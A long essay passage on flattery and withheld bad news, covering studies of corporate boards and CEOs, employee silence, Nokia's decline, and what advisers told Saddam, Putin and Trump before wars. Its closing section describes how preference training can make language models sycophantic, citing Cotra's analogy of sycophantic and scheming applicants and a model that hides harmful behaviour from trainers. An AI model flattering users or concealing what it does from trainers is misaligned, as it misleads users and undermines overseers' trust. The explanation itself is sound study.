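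A second survey, of 760 outside directors at 300 companies, found that flattery and favours helped directors win further board seats more than advising or monitoring management did. According to Women in Management Review's *Conformity, flattery, and favors, more than competence, make for influence* (2007), paying a well-placed colleague a couple of extra compliments, doing them one more favour and disagreeing with them one less time together raised a director's chance of a seat on that colleague's board by more than 70 per cent. Giving management advice seven times a year instead of twice raised it by about 30 per cent, and monitoring management closely lowered it. Earlier work by Westphal and Poonam Khanna found that directors who helped to curb a chief executive's power received fewer invitations to informal meetings with directors of other firms, who also asked for their advice less often.

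Women, ethnic minorities and managers without elite credentials may have had to defer more than most to reach a board, since ingratiation made more difference for them in the 2006 study. In the 2007 study, which looked at people already on boards, women and minorities gained less than white men from the same amount of flattery. "Women and minorities just have to kiss up more," Westphal told the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007).

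### Why chief executives fall for it

Flattery can mislead chief executives because senior managers are good at disguising it. A later study by Stern and Westphal found that managers who flattered subtly were more likely to win board seats, according to the Kellogg School of Management (2010). A manager might present a compliment as a request for advice, or begin by mentioning a religion or political party he shares with the chief executive.

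In a study described by the University of Michigan, successful executives thought themselves into admiring a high-status colleague shortly before meeting him. The colleagues rated these executives as very likeable, which suggests that they did not find them insincere. Plutarch's advice on spotting flatterers is less useful here, because such an executive may mean what he says by the time he speaks.

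*Study*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on a survey of 3,895 pairs of chief executives and top managers, in which managers who ingratiated themselves with the chief executive could come to resent him and criticise him to journalists. Xenophon's Hiero had a similar complaint about the people who made the greatest show of loving him.

### What flattery did to 451 chief executives

Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, studied how flattery affects the person flattered. In January 2001 they wrote to the chief executives of 1,350 American public companies with sales above $100 million, and 572 replied. They also wrote to 7,683 outside directors and senior managers, at the same companies and at others, who were well placed to flatter those chief executives, and 3,135 replied. The researchers dropped chief executives who left within three years or about whom too few directors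 had answered, for a final sample of 451.

Six questions measured flattery and false agreement over the previous year. On average, colleagues admitted to giving the chief executive 3.64 compliments each that slightly exaggerated his or her insight into a strategic issue, and to agreeing 3.31 times with a strategic view they did not completely share. There were about 13 such colleagues for each chief executive who replied, so a typical chief executive may have heard an exaggerated compliment almost every week.

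The chief executives also rated their own strategic judgement and leadership against those of their peers, and their colleagues rated them on the same scale. Park and colleagues used the gap between the two ratings to measure overconfidence. Chief executives who received more flattery were more overconfident, but the simple correlation was modest, at 0.24, so flattery alone would account for about 6 per cent of the variation. Colleagues privately rated the most flattered chief executives about as highly as the others, so the gap did not arise because flatterers had targeted weak ones.

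The researchers measured changes in strategy over the next two years by combining spending on advertising, research, plant and overheads with debt and the range of businesses the company was in. When a company was doing worse than its competitors, chief executives whom flattery had made overconfident changed strategy less. On average, companies that changed less also performed worse later. The measure does not distinguish wise changes from foolish ones, and some of these chief executives may have been right to wait.

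Flattered chief executives received about as much bad news from colleagues as other chief executives did, whether about the company's performance, its competitors or what outsiders thought of its strategy. A lack of bad news therefore does not seem to explain why they carried on despite their problems. Most of the potential flatterers worked outside the company, and the results were similar when the researchers left out subordinates.

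Colleagues misrepresented their opinions of the chief executive, but they did not measurably reduce the supply of unwelcome facts. Park and colleagues think that overconfident chief executives blame poor results on the industry or on the managers who carried out the plan. If they are right, protecting people who report bad news would not have helped these companies much, because the bad news was already reaching the chief executive.

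The study cannot prove that flattery caused the overconfidence, because vain people may attract flatterers. The main results held when the researchers controlled for a measure of narcissism and, for 313 chief executives, for earlier overconfidence. Still, Westphal is an author of all these studies of flattery and boards, and they rely on surveys of busy executives, which other researchers would find hard to repeat.

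### Dismissal as a correction

Flattery eventually hurt the chief executives too. At companies performing at least one standard deviation below average, an increase of one standard deviation in flattery made the board 64 per cent more likely to dismiss the chief executive. A 10 per cent risk of dismissal, for example, would rise to about 16 per cent. (The match with the 2006 figure is a coincidence.)

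Boards therefore provide some correction, but slowly. The study covered flattery in 2000, changes of strategy from 2001 to 2003, performance two years after that, and then dismissals over another two years. Shareholders and employees could suffer from a bad strategy for five years or more before the board acted. Dismissing a chief executive also doesn't stop people from flattering the next one.

The study left out chief executives who left within three years, so it cannot show how often boards act faster. More independent boards, such as those with a separate chair and more directors who had joined before the chief executive, were not significantly more likely to dismiss him or to see a change of strategy. Chief executives with high social status received the most flattery and were generally less likely to lose their jobs, although poor results weakened that protection.

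### What employees keep to themselves

Employees who may not be close enough to the chief executive to flatter him can still keep quiet. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that silence often spreads through a whole company. Managers fear negative feedback, and may also believe that employees are selfish, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy, so they centralise decisions and provide few ways to raise a problem. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, and managers mistake their silence for agreement.

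Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) then interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. Of these, 85 per cent recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The concern was often about the competence of a colleague or the boss. The most common reason for silence, given by about 30 per cent, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. A quarter thought that nothing would change, and slightly fewer feared punishment. The sample is too small to show how common silence is, but the answers suggest that a manager's promise not to punish anyone addresses only one of several reasons for it.

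In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson studied beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. For example, employees assume that the boss is attached to the current way of doing things and will take a suggestion as an insult. They also believe that they need solid data or a finished solution before speaking up, and that they must never correct the boss in public or go over his head. Across four studies, these beliefs helped explain silence that several other causes did not account for.

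Employees bring such beliefs from earlier jobs and from dealing with parents and teachers. A new chief executive who has never punished a critic may therefore inherit a silent staff. Because they don't speak up, they never find out how she would have reacted. Even if employees lost these beliefs, the MUM effect would probably keep some of them quiet.

### Leaders who discount advice and leaders who avoid it

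In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), Kelly See, Elizabeth Morrison and colleagues found that people with more power were more confident in their own judgement and gave advice less weight. In one of their four studies, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how readily they took advice. In two others, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to feel more powerful than others, then had them make estimates and showed them somebody else's. In the last experiment, participants with more power also gave less accurate final answers.

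A little arithmetic shows what they lose. Suppose that a manager and an adviser make independent estimates that are equally good, each with an error variance of 1. If the manager gives the advice a weight of w, the error variance of her final estimate is

(1 − w)² + w².

With equal weights, the error variance falls to 0.5. If she gives the advice a weight of only 0.2, the variance is 0.68. The extra error comes from her weighting, since the adviser is perfectly honest.

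*Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014), by Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel, also links employees' silence to managers' lack of confidence. In a field study, managers who doubted their ability to do their job asked employees for less input, and employees spoke up less. In an experiment, people who were made to feel less capable as managers protected their egos by asking for less input and giving a worse evaluation to an employee who offered some.

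The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of confidence. A chief executive may be sure of his plan but secretly unsure whether he deserves his position. His insecurity then stops him from asking for advice, and his certainty makes him dismiss any he gets anyway. Praise might make him more willing to ask for advice but less willing to use it, so its overall effect is hard to predict.

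### Nokia and its operating system

The Finnish company Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, the year Apple introduced the iPhone. Most of Nokia's smartphones ran Symbian, an operating system descended from software for small electronic organisers and poorly suited to large touchscreens. In 2013 Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft.

For *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), Timo Vuori and Quy Huy interviewed 76 people about Nokia, including top and middle managers, engineers and outside experts. They concluded that fear had divided the company. Top managers feared competitors and shareholders, while middle managers feared their superiors and one another. Interviewees described bosses who shouted at people and threatened their jobs. One middle manager would not challenge a decision because he had a family and small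 children.

The two fears reinforced each other. Top managers, worried about the iPhone, pressed staff for new phones quickly but did not fully explain how serious the threat was. Middle managers were afraid to say that the software could not be ready in time, so they kept quiet or gave optimistic accounts of its progress. Top managers, few of whom were software experts, came to overestimate what Nokia could do. They pushed for more phones in the short term and neglected the longer work of building a better operating system.

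If the interviews are reliable, middle managers did withhold bad news, but top managers seem to have been only partly misled. They could buy an iPhone and compare it with Nokia's own products, but they relied heavily on their staff to learn the state of unfinished software. They also seem to have believed the optimistic accounts of what Nokia could deliver. However, they did not think Symbian was good and knew the company needed something better. They feared that customers and investors would desert Nokia if they admitted this in public.

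It is much less clear that better reports would have saved Nokia. The company would still have needed years to replace Symbian. Google gave Android away to any manufacturer that wanted it. As buyers moved to Android and the iPhone, developers wrote their apps for those instead. BlackBerry and Palm lost their positions in the same market. Unless their staff were as frightened as Nokia's, fear cannot be the main reason the older phone makers failed.

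Yves Doz and Keeley Wilson put more weight on Nokia's structure in *Ringtone* (2017). In 2004 the company reorganised so that product teams had to compete for shared resources, and several important executives left. Doz has written that by 2009 Nokia was using 57 incompatible versions of its operating system. Even an engineer willing to report honestly would have had trouble estimating when the software would be finished.

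Vuori and Huy's interviews also took place after everyone knew the outcome. Middle managers had a reason to say that their bosses were frightening, and top managers had a reason to say that their staff had misled them. The accounts from different levels fit together, which makes them more believable, but they are better evidence of why Nokia was slow to face its problem than of its ability to solve it.

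### What seems to help

Among the 451 chief executives, those who more often asked for strategic advice from people who were not their friends, or whose careers had been in a different field from their own, changed strategy more. This suggests that asking such people for advice is one simple remedy, though chief executives who were already considering a change may have been more likely to ask.

Most research inside companies has been about psychological safety, which Edmondson (1999) defined as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, she studied 51 teams at a manufacturer. Teams that felt safer did more to learn from errors and feedback, and teams that did more of this learning tended to perform better. In *Psychological Safety: A Meta-Analytic Review and Extension*, Lance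 Frazier and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples and found that psychological safety had a correlation of about 0.5 with sharing information and about 0.4 with doing one's tasks well.

These are large correlations for workplace research, but they probably overstate what a company would gain by making its teams feel safer. In many such studies, the same people rate both how safe their team feels and how it behaves, so a generally contented employee gives high marks to both. Good results may also make a team feel safe.

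Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant provide stronger evidence in *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain* (2022), because they randomly assigned leaders either to ask their teams for feedback or to share criticism they had already received. A year later, psychological safety had improved in the teams whose leaders had shared criticism, but asking for feedback had no lasting effect. A leader who repeats an unflattering remark about himself gives his staff some evidence that the person who made it came to no harm.

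When employees become more willing to report problems, a company may look worse for a while. In an earlier study of hospital units, Edmondson found that those with better leadership and more openness reported more drug errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit them. A head office that ranked units by reported errors would therefore penalize those whose staff reported errors honestly.

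Some leaders appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured plan. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey tested this practice with 201 employees and managers in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). Groups of three made a business decision and could ask for more information first. In some groups all three members already preferred the same option, while in others they disagreed, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from choosing mainly information that supported what they already preferred.

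Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), where groups produced more original solutions when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. Listeners can discount an objection when they know the speaker has to make it. The researchers chose each group's members, but a chief executive usually picks his own senior team and can leave out people who would disagree with him.

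## What leaders were told before and during three wars: Iraq, Ukraine and Iran

Governments can keep what advisers said before a war secret for decades, whereas a company's bad news eventually appears in its accounts. Three recent wars are partial exceptions. The United States captured many of Saddam Hussein's records and officials after it invaded Iraq in 2003. Within weeks of Donald Trump's attack on Iran in February 2026, American officials began telling journalists about the briefings he had received. Much less has come out of the Kremlin about Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in 2022, although that decision is the central example in the post that named yes-man psychosis.

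### Saddam Hussein's view of his own war

The American military commissioned a study of Saddam's government called the Iraqi Perspectives Project. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, its researchers interviewed dozens of captured leaders and used hundreds of thousands of Iraqi documents. *Saddam Only Ever Dreamt About WMDs* (Sieff, 2006) quotes the project's finding that at the end of March 2003, more than a week into the invasion, Saddam apparently still thought the war was going as he had expected. American troops took the centre of Baghdad on 9 April.

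The study also concluded that Saddam and the people around him "believed virtually every word issued by their own propaganda machine". If so, some of his advisers misled him without lying. A minister who believes an official statement will repeat it sincerely, and a leader who hears his own claim from someone else may take it as confirmation.

Other officials had good reason to keep quiet. In 1982, when Iraq was doing badly in its war with Iran, the health minister, Riyadh Ibrahim Hussein, reportedly suggested that Saddam step aside for a while to make peace easier. Saddam had him killed. Accounts of the episode differ, and the government accused the minister of importing a dangerous medicine. Captured officers later described a system in which commanders and weapons officials routinely exaggerated what they had. These officers were talking to the army that had just beaten them, and they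 had every reason to blame Saddam, but candour in his government was undoubtedly dangerous.

Saddam misled his subordinates about banned weapons. *Saddam's Delusions* (Woods, Lacey and Murray, 2006) cites testimony from his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as "Chemical Ali" for gassing Kurdish civilians. Al-Majid was convinced that Iraq no longer had such weapons, but said that many in the ruling circle never stopped believing it did. When members of the Revolutionary Command Council asked, Saddam told them that Iraq had none. He refused to remove all doubt in public because he thought that would invite an attack.

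According to Opinio Juris' *What Was Saddam Thinking?* (2006), Saddam wanted others in the region to think he might have the weapons, and decided only in the last months before the war that this was too dangerous. He then cooperated fully with the inspectors, but he had lied so often that nobody believed him, so the Americans learned as little from his cooperation as Hiero did from his courtiers' praise.

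False, flattering reports probably do more to explain why Saddam defended Iraq so badly than why he failed to prevent the invasion. Almost everyone he could ask about the state of his army was afraid of him. But foreign television showed the American build-up in Kuwait for months, and his officers knew no more about American intentions than he did. After his capture, he told George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him, that he had expected a few days of air strikes like those of 1998, a conclusion he seems to have drawn from his own experience.

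### What Putin expected in Ukraine

johnswentworth remembers reading commentary from RAND and others before February 2022 which held that an invasion of Ukraine would be so stupid that Russia must be bluffing. When Putin invaded anyway, the post concluded that he had expected to win in days with little Western interference, and that his advisers had told him so. Those are two separate claims.

There is fairly good evidence that Russia expected a quick victory. On 26 February, two days into the invasion, the state news agency RIA Novosti published an article celebrating Russia's victory, apparently by mistake, and then took it down. Some of the first columns sent towards Kyiv included riot police, who are useful for controlling crowds but not for fighting an army. Russia did not call up reservists until September.

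The evidence that advisers misled Putin is weaker. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that the FSB, the security service responsible for much of Russia's intelligence work in Ukraine, had confidently told the Kremlin that the Ukrainian government would soon fall. The FSB also had access to polls in which many Ukrainians said they would resist. If it left those polls out, it distorted its reports in the way the theory predicts. But the newspaper relied heavily on Ukrainian and Western security officials, and outsiders have not seen the reports Putin received.

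The meeting of Russia's Security Council that state television broadcast on 21 February is better known. Putin sat at a desk far from his senior officials and asked each in turn whether Russia should recognise two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, first suggested giving Western governments one last chance to put pressure on Kyiv. Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin stammered, then said he supported the regions joining Russia, and Putin pointed out that nobody was discussing that.

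The film shows Naryshkin, a spy chief, so anxious to agree with Putin that he endorsed the wrong thing. But Putin staged the meeting for an audience, and nobody there openly proposed a full invasion, so the film reveals little about what Naryshkin told him in private. Naryshkin may have softened bad news out of fear, or he may have been just as afraid but reported accurately and then supported whatever Putin decided.

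Putin's isolation may have made matters worse. One reader of johnswentworth's post pointed to Putin's reported terror of catching Covid. During the pandemic, many visitors had to quarantine for days before seeing him, and he received foreign leaders across a very long table. This would have cut him off from casual conversation with people outside his circle and left him time with his own ideas. In July 2021 he published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians are one people, which suggests he did not need the FSB to persuade him that many Ukrainians would accept Russian rule.

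A month into the war in Ukraine, American and British officials made the best-known statements about yes-men around Putin. On 30 March 2022, Kate Bedingfield, a White House spokeswoman, said that his advisers were misinforming him about the army's performance and the damage from sanctions because they were too afraid to tell him the truth. Jeremy Fleming, the head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said much the same in a speech in Australia the next day. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that the Americans did not understand Putin or how he made decisions.

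Both governments were helping Ukraine and had an interest in making Putin distrust his generals. They may still have been right, since their agencies had correctly predicted the invasion when many others doubted it. But their statements were mainly about the period after the invasion began, so they are poor evidence of what Putin heard before it.

Putin had access to other sources. William Burns, the director of the CIA, travelled to Moscow in November 2021 to warn the Kremlin of the consequences of an invasion. In early February 2022 Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel, wrote in a Russian military newspaper that Ukrainians would not welcome Russian troops, that air strikes would not bring a quick victory and that the West would send weapons.

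People who weren't yes-men also underestimated Ukraine. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who led the American Defense Intelligence Agency, told the Senate after the invasion that he had wrongly doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight. His government wanted Ukraine to survive, and nobody in Moscow could punish him. If Russian intelligence officers made the same mistake, some of them probably believed what they reported.

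People who doubt that yes-men caused the invasion can also argue that Putin wanted the war and accepted the risk. Suppose that subduing Ukraine is worth B to him and that a failed attempt costs him C. If p is the chance of success, he should invade when

p > C / (B + C).

If a leader thinks he would gain four times as much from a successful invasion as he would lose from a failed one, he should invade whenever the chance of success is above 20 per cent. He would then invade whether an honest adviser put the chance at 40 per cent or a flatterer put it at 90.

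Some of what Putin did fits this view. Reuters reported in September 2022 that his aide Dmitry Kozak had told him, as the war began, that Ukraine would agree to stay out of NATO, and that Putin had rejected the deal. The Kremlin denied it. After his forces failed to take Kyiv, Putin called up 300,000 reservists and claimed four more Ukrainian regions for Russia. Three years into the war, Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine and he was still in power, so he may think the war was worth it.

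His persistence is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a leader who is already fighting may continue for fear that defeat could cost him his position, which was not at risk in the same way before he attacked. Even if better advice would not have stopped him from invading, it would probably have changed how he did it. Sending riot police towards Kyiv seems reasonable with a 90 per cent chance of success, but with a 40 per cent chance a leader would call up the reservists first.

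It seems likely that the reports Putin received about Ukraine were somewhat distorted, and he probably believed he would win quickly. But he also had contrary information, and it is unclear whether he would still have invaded if his advisers had been braver.

### The warnings before the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade. By late August the war had killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members, according to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026). Most accounts of how Trump decided to attack come from anonymous officials. Many of them benefit if readers believe they foresaw the trouble, so their accounts deserve some caution, particularly when only one newspaper has reported them.

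*How Trump Took the U.S. to War With Iran* (Swan and Haberman, 2026), a New York Times article drawn from their book about Trump, is the most detailed account. They write that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, came to the White House on 11 February and argued that a joint attack could destroy Iran's missile programme in weeks and help bring down its government. He also said the regime would be too weak to block the Strait of Hormuz. Trump told him it sounded good.

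American intelligence analysts spent that night checking the Israeli presentation. They divided it into four aims: killing Iran's supreme leader, crippling its ability to threaten its neighbours, starting a popular uprising and installing a secular government. The next day they reported that American forces could achieve the first two, but that the plans for an uprising and a new government were detached from reality. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, told Trump that the Israeli scenarios for regime change were "farcical".

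The Wall Street Journal published one account two weeks into the war, which To Vima republished, and another in August, which appeared in Hindustan Times as *The Warnings That Came Before a War Now Reaching the Six-Month Mark*. Both accounts, like the New York Times' reporting, describe advisers who gave Trump much unwelcome information but rarely told him not to attack.

| Person | What he or she reportedly told Trump | View on attacking | Account |
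|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Netanyahu | Iran would be too weak to close the strait | In favour | Swan and Haberman |
| Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | The military would deal with any complications | In favour | Hindustan Times; Swan and Haberman |
| Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Iran could close the strait with mines, drones and missiles, and a war would use up scarce munitions | None given | To Vima; Swan and Haberman |
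| Tulsi Gabbard, director of national intelligence | Iran would rush to close the strait, and a more hard-line government would probably take over | None reported | Hindustan Times |
| JD Vance, vice president | A war could cause regional chaos and huge casualties, and would feel like a betrayal to many voters | Against, but would support Trump | Swan and Haberman |

The White House does not dispute that Trump knew about the danger to the strait. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the Pentagon had planned for its closure for decades and that the administration had included it in its own plans, according to To Vima. Caine's spokesman said that the general had explained the risks of each option. This makes the warnings about Hormuz more credible than most of what anonymous officials have said about the war, because it comes on the record from people who work for Trump. (It also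 suited them to deny that the closure had caught anyone unprepared.)

Trump answered the warnings by telling his team that Iran would probably give in before it closed the strait, and that the military could handle it if he was wrong. He had some grounds for confidence. Iran had responded weakly when he bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and in January 2026 American commandos had captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro, without losing anyone. But when the commentator Tucker Carlson asked him how he knew that a war with Iran would be all right, he reportedly replied, "Because it always is." A leader who reasons this way from his own record can become overconfident even if nobody flatters him.

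Swan and Haberman describe how a warning can reach a president and still lose much of its force. Caine thought it was not his job to tell Trump what to do, and he avoided taking a position so persistently that he could seem to argue every side. He might explain how hard one part of the operation would be, then mention that the United States had a practically unlimited supply of cheap guided bombs. He meant these as separate observations, but Trump seemed to think the second cancelled out the first. Some of Caine's colleagues believed that he thought the war was a terrible idea, but he never told Trump so.

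This is closer to the MUM effect than to the behaviour of a yes-man. Caine repeatedly brought up facts that Trump did not want to hear, but he kept his own opinion of the war to himself. A general has good reasons to leave the decision to an elected president. But saying that Iran "could" close the strait gives no idea how likely that is. A president who would call off the attack if the chance were above 30 per cent can hear such a warning, guess that it is 10 per cent, and go ahead with a clear conscience.

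Other advisers held back. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, preferred to keep up the pressure on Iran without a full-scale war, but did not try to talk Trump out of one. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, worried about petrol prices before the midterm elections, but did not think it was her place to object to a military decision in front of others. At the last meeting, on 26 February, Vance told Trump that the war was a bad idea but that he would support it. Several advisers said that Trump had in effect made up his mind weeks earlier.

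*When Warning Loses to Permission*, a commentary on the site Just Security, calls this "permission capture". It argues that the intelligence agencies did their job, but that Trump valued the voices that let him act over those that made action look difficult. *Missing Intelligence*, from the British defence institute RUSI, likewise concludes that American intelligence had little influence on the White House's decisions about Iran.

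Just Security also considers a kinder reading, in which Trump faced a contested picture and made a defensible judgement that turned out badly. It rejects this reading because most of his senior security officials flatly dismissed the idea of changing the regime by force. That reason is not entirely convincing, because according to Swan and Haberman, Trump said that regime change would be "their problem" and did not make his decision depend on it, and the analysts thought his two other aims were achievable. But he called on Iranians to overthrow their government when he announced the attack, so he can hardly have given up the idea.

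The worst distortion before the war therefore came from a foreign ally, and Trump's own officials corrected it within a day. Several of them told him about the main danger, but he went ahead because he thought it would not happen or the military could cope. If the accounts are right, he did not depend on yes-men for that belief, and in this respect he was closer to Stalin in 1941 than to Mao in 1958.

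Protecting messengers or finding other sources would have done little good, because Trump had heard the warning and didn't believe it. Just Security suggests giving Congress a record of what the intelligence agencies had assessed before a president used force, including their doubts and disagreements. A president who expects others to read the warnings may take them more seriously, though this would not have stopped the attack. Advisers could also quantify a risk and say what they would do about it.

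### What reached Trump during the war

More evidence that aides were selecting what Trump saw emerged after the war began. Mint's *Trump's war briefings feature daily video clips of US military strikes* relays an NBC News report from the fourth week that military officials prepared a daily video for him, usually about two minutes long, of the most successful American strikes from the previous 48 hours. One official described the clips as "stuff blowing up". Another said that briefings about American victories tended to get a better reaction from Trump's aides. This gave officers an incentive to emphasize victories, which they could do without lying.

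The videos seem to have affected what Trump believed. He reportedly asked in private why the press did not show the successes he was seeing. According to the report quoted in Mediaite's *Trump Gets Daily Video War Briefings of ‘Stuff Blowing Up’*, some of his allies worried that he was not receiving the full picture, or was receiving it and not taking it in. Better briefings would not help if he was not taking it in.

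The officials who spoke to NBC also said that he talked to military and intelligence advisers and to foreign leaders, and followed the news. LiFO's *NBC*, a Greek summary of the report, says that he first learned from the media about an Iranian strike on American refuelling aircraft in Saudi Arabia. His staff had not told him promptly about this serious loss. Leavitt called the claim that he was not fully informed "absolutely false" and said that he expected complete honesty from his top advisers.

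Time magazine reported on 2 April that Wiles was worried about aides giving Trump a "rose-colored view". The passage quoted in AlterNet's *Top White House official warns aides against selling Trump 'rose-colored view'* is about how Americans saw the war, but several outlets presented her concern as a warning about the war itself. Aides could mislead Trump about polls even if they were honest with him about the fighting.

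Trump reportedly heard both good and bad news from those polls. Two weeks into the war, according to To Vima, his team was showing him figures which they said proved that the war was popular with his supporters. In the third week, according to Adevărul's summary of the Time report, *Culisele dezbaterilor de la Casa Albă privind o rampă de ieșire*, his longtime pollster Tony Fabrizio told him that public support was falling. Wiles and a small group of advisers added that a longer war would hurt him and his party in November. Both sets of figures may have been accurate, because a president's base can support a war that is unpopular with everyone else.

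Trump seems to have acted on the bad news eventually. When he accepted an interim agreement with Iran in June, he justified it to confidants by citing a White House poll in which nearly 80 per cent of Americans wanted a deal, whatever its terms, according to Hindustan Times. So if aides kept unwelcome polls from him in March, they had stopped by June.

A commentary that the blog beSpacific reposted as *The Aides Keeping the President in the Dark* argues that aides screened and sanitised Trump's wartime updates. It cites reports that he was shocked at how easily Iran took control of the strait. But he could have been warned about this and dismissed the warning. Hegseth was reportedly surprised by the scale of Iran's retaliation too, so he cannot have been hiding from Trump that he expected it.

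Aides sometimes withheld information for reasons unrelated to flattery. In April, while American forces searched for two airmen missing in Iran, aides kept Trump out of the room where officials were following the rescue minute by minute. They thought his impatience would not help and told him only about the important moments, according to a Wall Street Journal account published in Greek by To Vima as *Ο Τραμπ κάνει τον σκληρό για τον πόλεμο* (2026). The same article recounts that Trump did not act on one optimistic briefing, in which officials told him that troops could successfully seize Kharg Island, from which Iran exports most of its oil. He refused to send them because he thought too many Americans would die.

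A senior official told Politico that the pressure to follow Trump "turns most of the Cabinet into yes people", according to The Daily Beast's *Cabinet Leak Exposes Alarming White House Trend*. Trump reportedly asks his secretaries questions he already knows the answers to, to see whether they will lie. He can catch false statements of fact this way, but he can't find out what a secretary really thinks of a plan. A White House spokesman denied that Trump's appointees treat him like a monarch.

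Researchers at Brookings found that Trump's team valued loyalty above everything else when it chose staff for his second term, and that fewer senior staff left than in his first. In a January 2026 interview carried by Michigan Public (2026), Chris Whipple, who has written a history of White House chiefs of staff, said that Trump had nobody who could tell him hard truths. A month later, according to the New York Times, several people did tell him hard truths. Choosing loyal people did not stop them from giving him bad news, although it may help explain why nearly all of them then went along with him.

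### Why leaders keep their experts at a distance

In *Bureaucracies at War*, the political scientist Tyler Jost argues that so many leaders go to war badly informed because the institutions that give a leader the best information also give officials the power to punish him. Many leaders therefore choose worse information to be politically safer. The dictators who prefer mediocre ministers make a similar trade-off, but with individuals rather than whole departments.

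*Bureaucracies at War* (2024) argues in its theory chapter that the best arrangement is an "integrated" one, in which many agencies take part and share information freely. The agencies can then catch one another's mistakes. If Russia's army planners had seen polls in which Ukrainians said they would fight, they might have asked why the plan included riot police. But officials who all know the same facts can also leak them, unite against a policy or, in a dictatorship, organise a coup.

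Jost compares countries statistically and studies China, India, Pakistan and the United States in detail. In the ChinaTalk interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, he describes how leaders gradually cut themselves off from their own sources of information, using Mao's border conflicts, Deng Xiaoping's 1979 invasion of Vietnam and Lyndon Johnson's war there as examples. He points out that Deng and Johnson had both recently succeeded a famous predecessor and had to secure their positions. *Decision-Making During International Crisis* applies his framework to six American crises, including the Berlin Blockade of 1948 and the Korean War.

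On this theory, a leader may hear little disagreement because he excluded experts from the discussion. But it is hard to prove that the institutions cause the miscalculation, because a leader already set on war has a reason to exclude experts who would object, and he might have ignored them anyway.

The decisions on Ukraine and Iran both came from small groups. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, learned of the invasion only hours before it began. The US National Security Council staff normally collects the views of different departments for the president. Ynet's *How Trump's gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) reports that this staff had shrunk, leaving fewer experts to shape policy on Iran.

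Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had deliberately kept the Iran group small to prevent leaks and let Trump react quickly. Trump also deceived his own staff because he was worried about leaks. *Leak-Wary Trump Pretended to Call Off Iran Attack* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Time's account of 27 February, when he found people he did not know in a makeshift situation room at his Florida estate and announced that the operation was off. He had already decided to attack that night, and he called a smaller group back once the room had emptied.

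Secrecy had a military purpose, because the opening strike depended on catching Iran's leaders at a meeting above ground. Trump still heard the warnings about Hormuz, since several of the people who gave them were in the small group. But secrecy deprived him of advice from people who would have to deal with the consequences. The treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to manage the oil shock, were not at the final meeting, and some senior diplomats responsible for the Middle East learned of the bombing from social media and the news.

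One question the planners left open was how to get American civilians out. According to To Vima, the State Department did not urge Americans to leave the region until after the war had started, when commercial airspace had already closed and tens of thousands were stranded. The department says it acted immediately to protect its staff and American citizens.

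## How language models came to flatter their users

A leader who cannot judge an adviser's work may judge the adviser by how agreeable the work sounds. Companies that train language models can have the same problem, and one AI researcher described it more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) imagined an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would make. Many people apply, but the child cannot check their references and has to choose by an interview or a trial.

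Some of the applicants are saints, who really want to look after the child. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, or schemers, who want the money for their own purposes. Asking applicants for a business plan may lead the child to choose a terrible one that sounds good. If the child picks whoever makes the most familiar decisions, the company will be run the way an eight-year-old would run it. A longer trial doesn't help much either, because a sycophant can keep a child happy for months.

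In the analogy, the child stands for the people who train a powerful model and can judge it mainly by its behaviour. Cotra describes a financial adviser model that earns approval when customers make a lot of money. It might learn to put their money into Ponzi schemes, which appear to pay excellent returns. If the trainers find out and penalise this, the model may become honest or just get better at hiding what it does.

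Cotra was mainly worried about future systems more capable than their trainers. She notes that optimists find the analogy too anthropomorphic, since a model may have no long-term goals. But training that rewards approval can produce AI sycophancy whether or not the model has goals. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with, praise or favour a person when the evidence does not warrant it. By late 2023, researchers had found chatbots agreeing with users who named the wrong author of a famous poem.

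### From people's choices to a trained model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually train it further on examples of good answers. Preference training comes after that, in four steps:

1. A model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. From many such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score. The gap between two scores should predict how often people choose one answer over the other.
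4. They adjust the language model so that it produces higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

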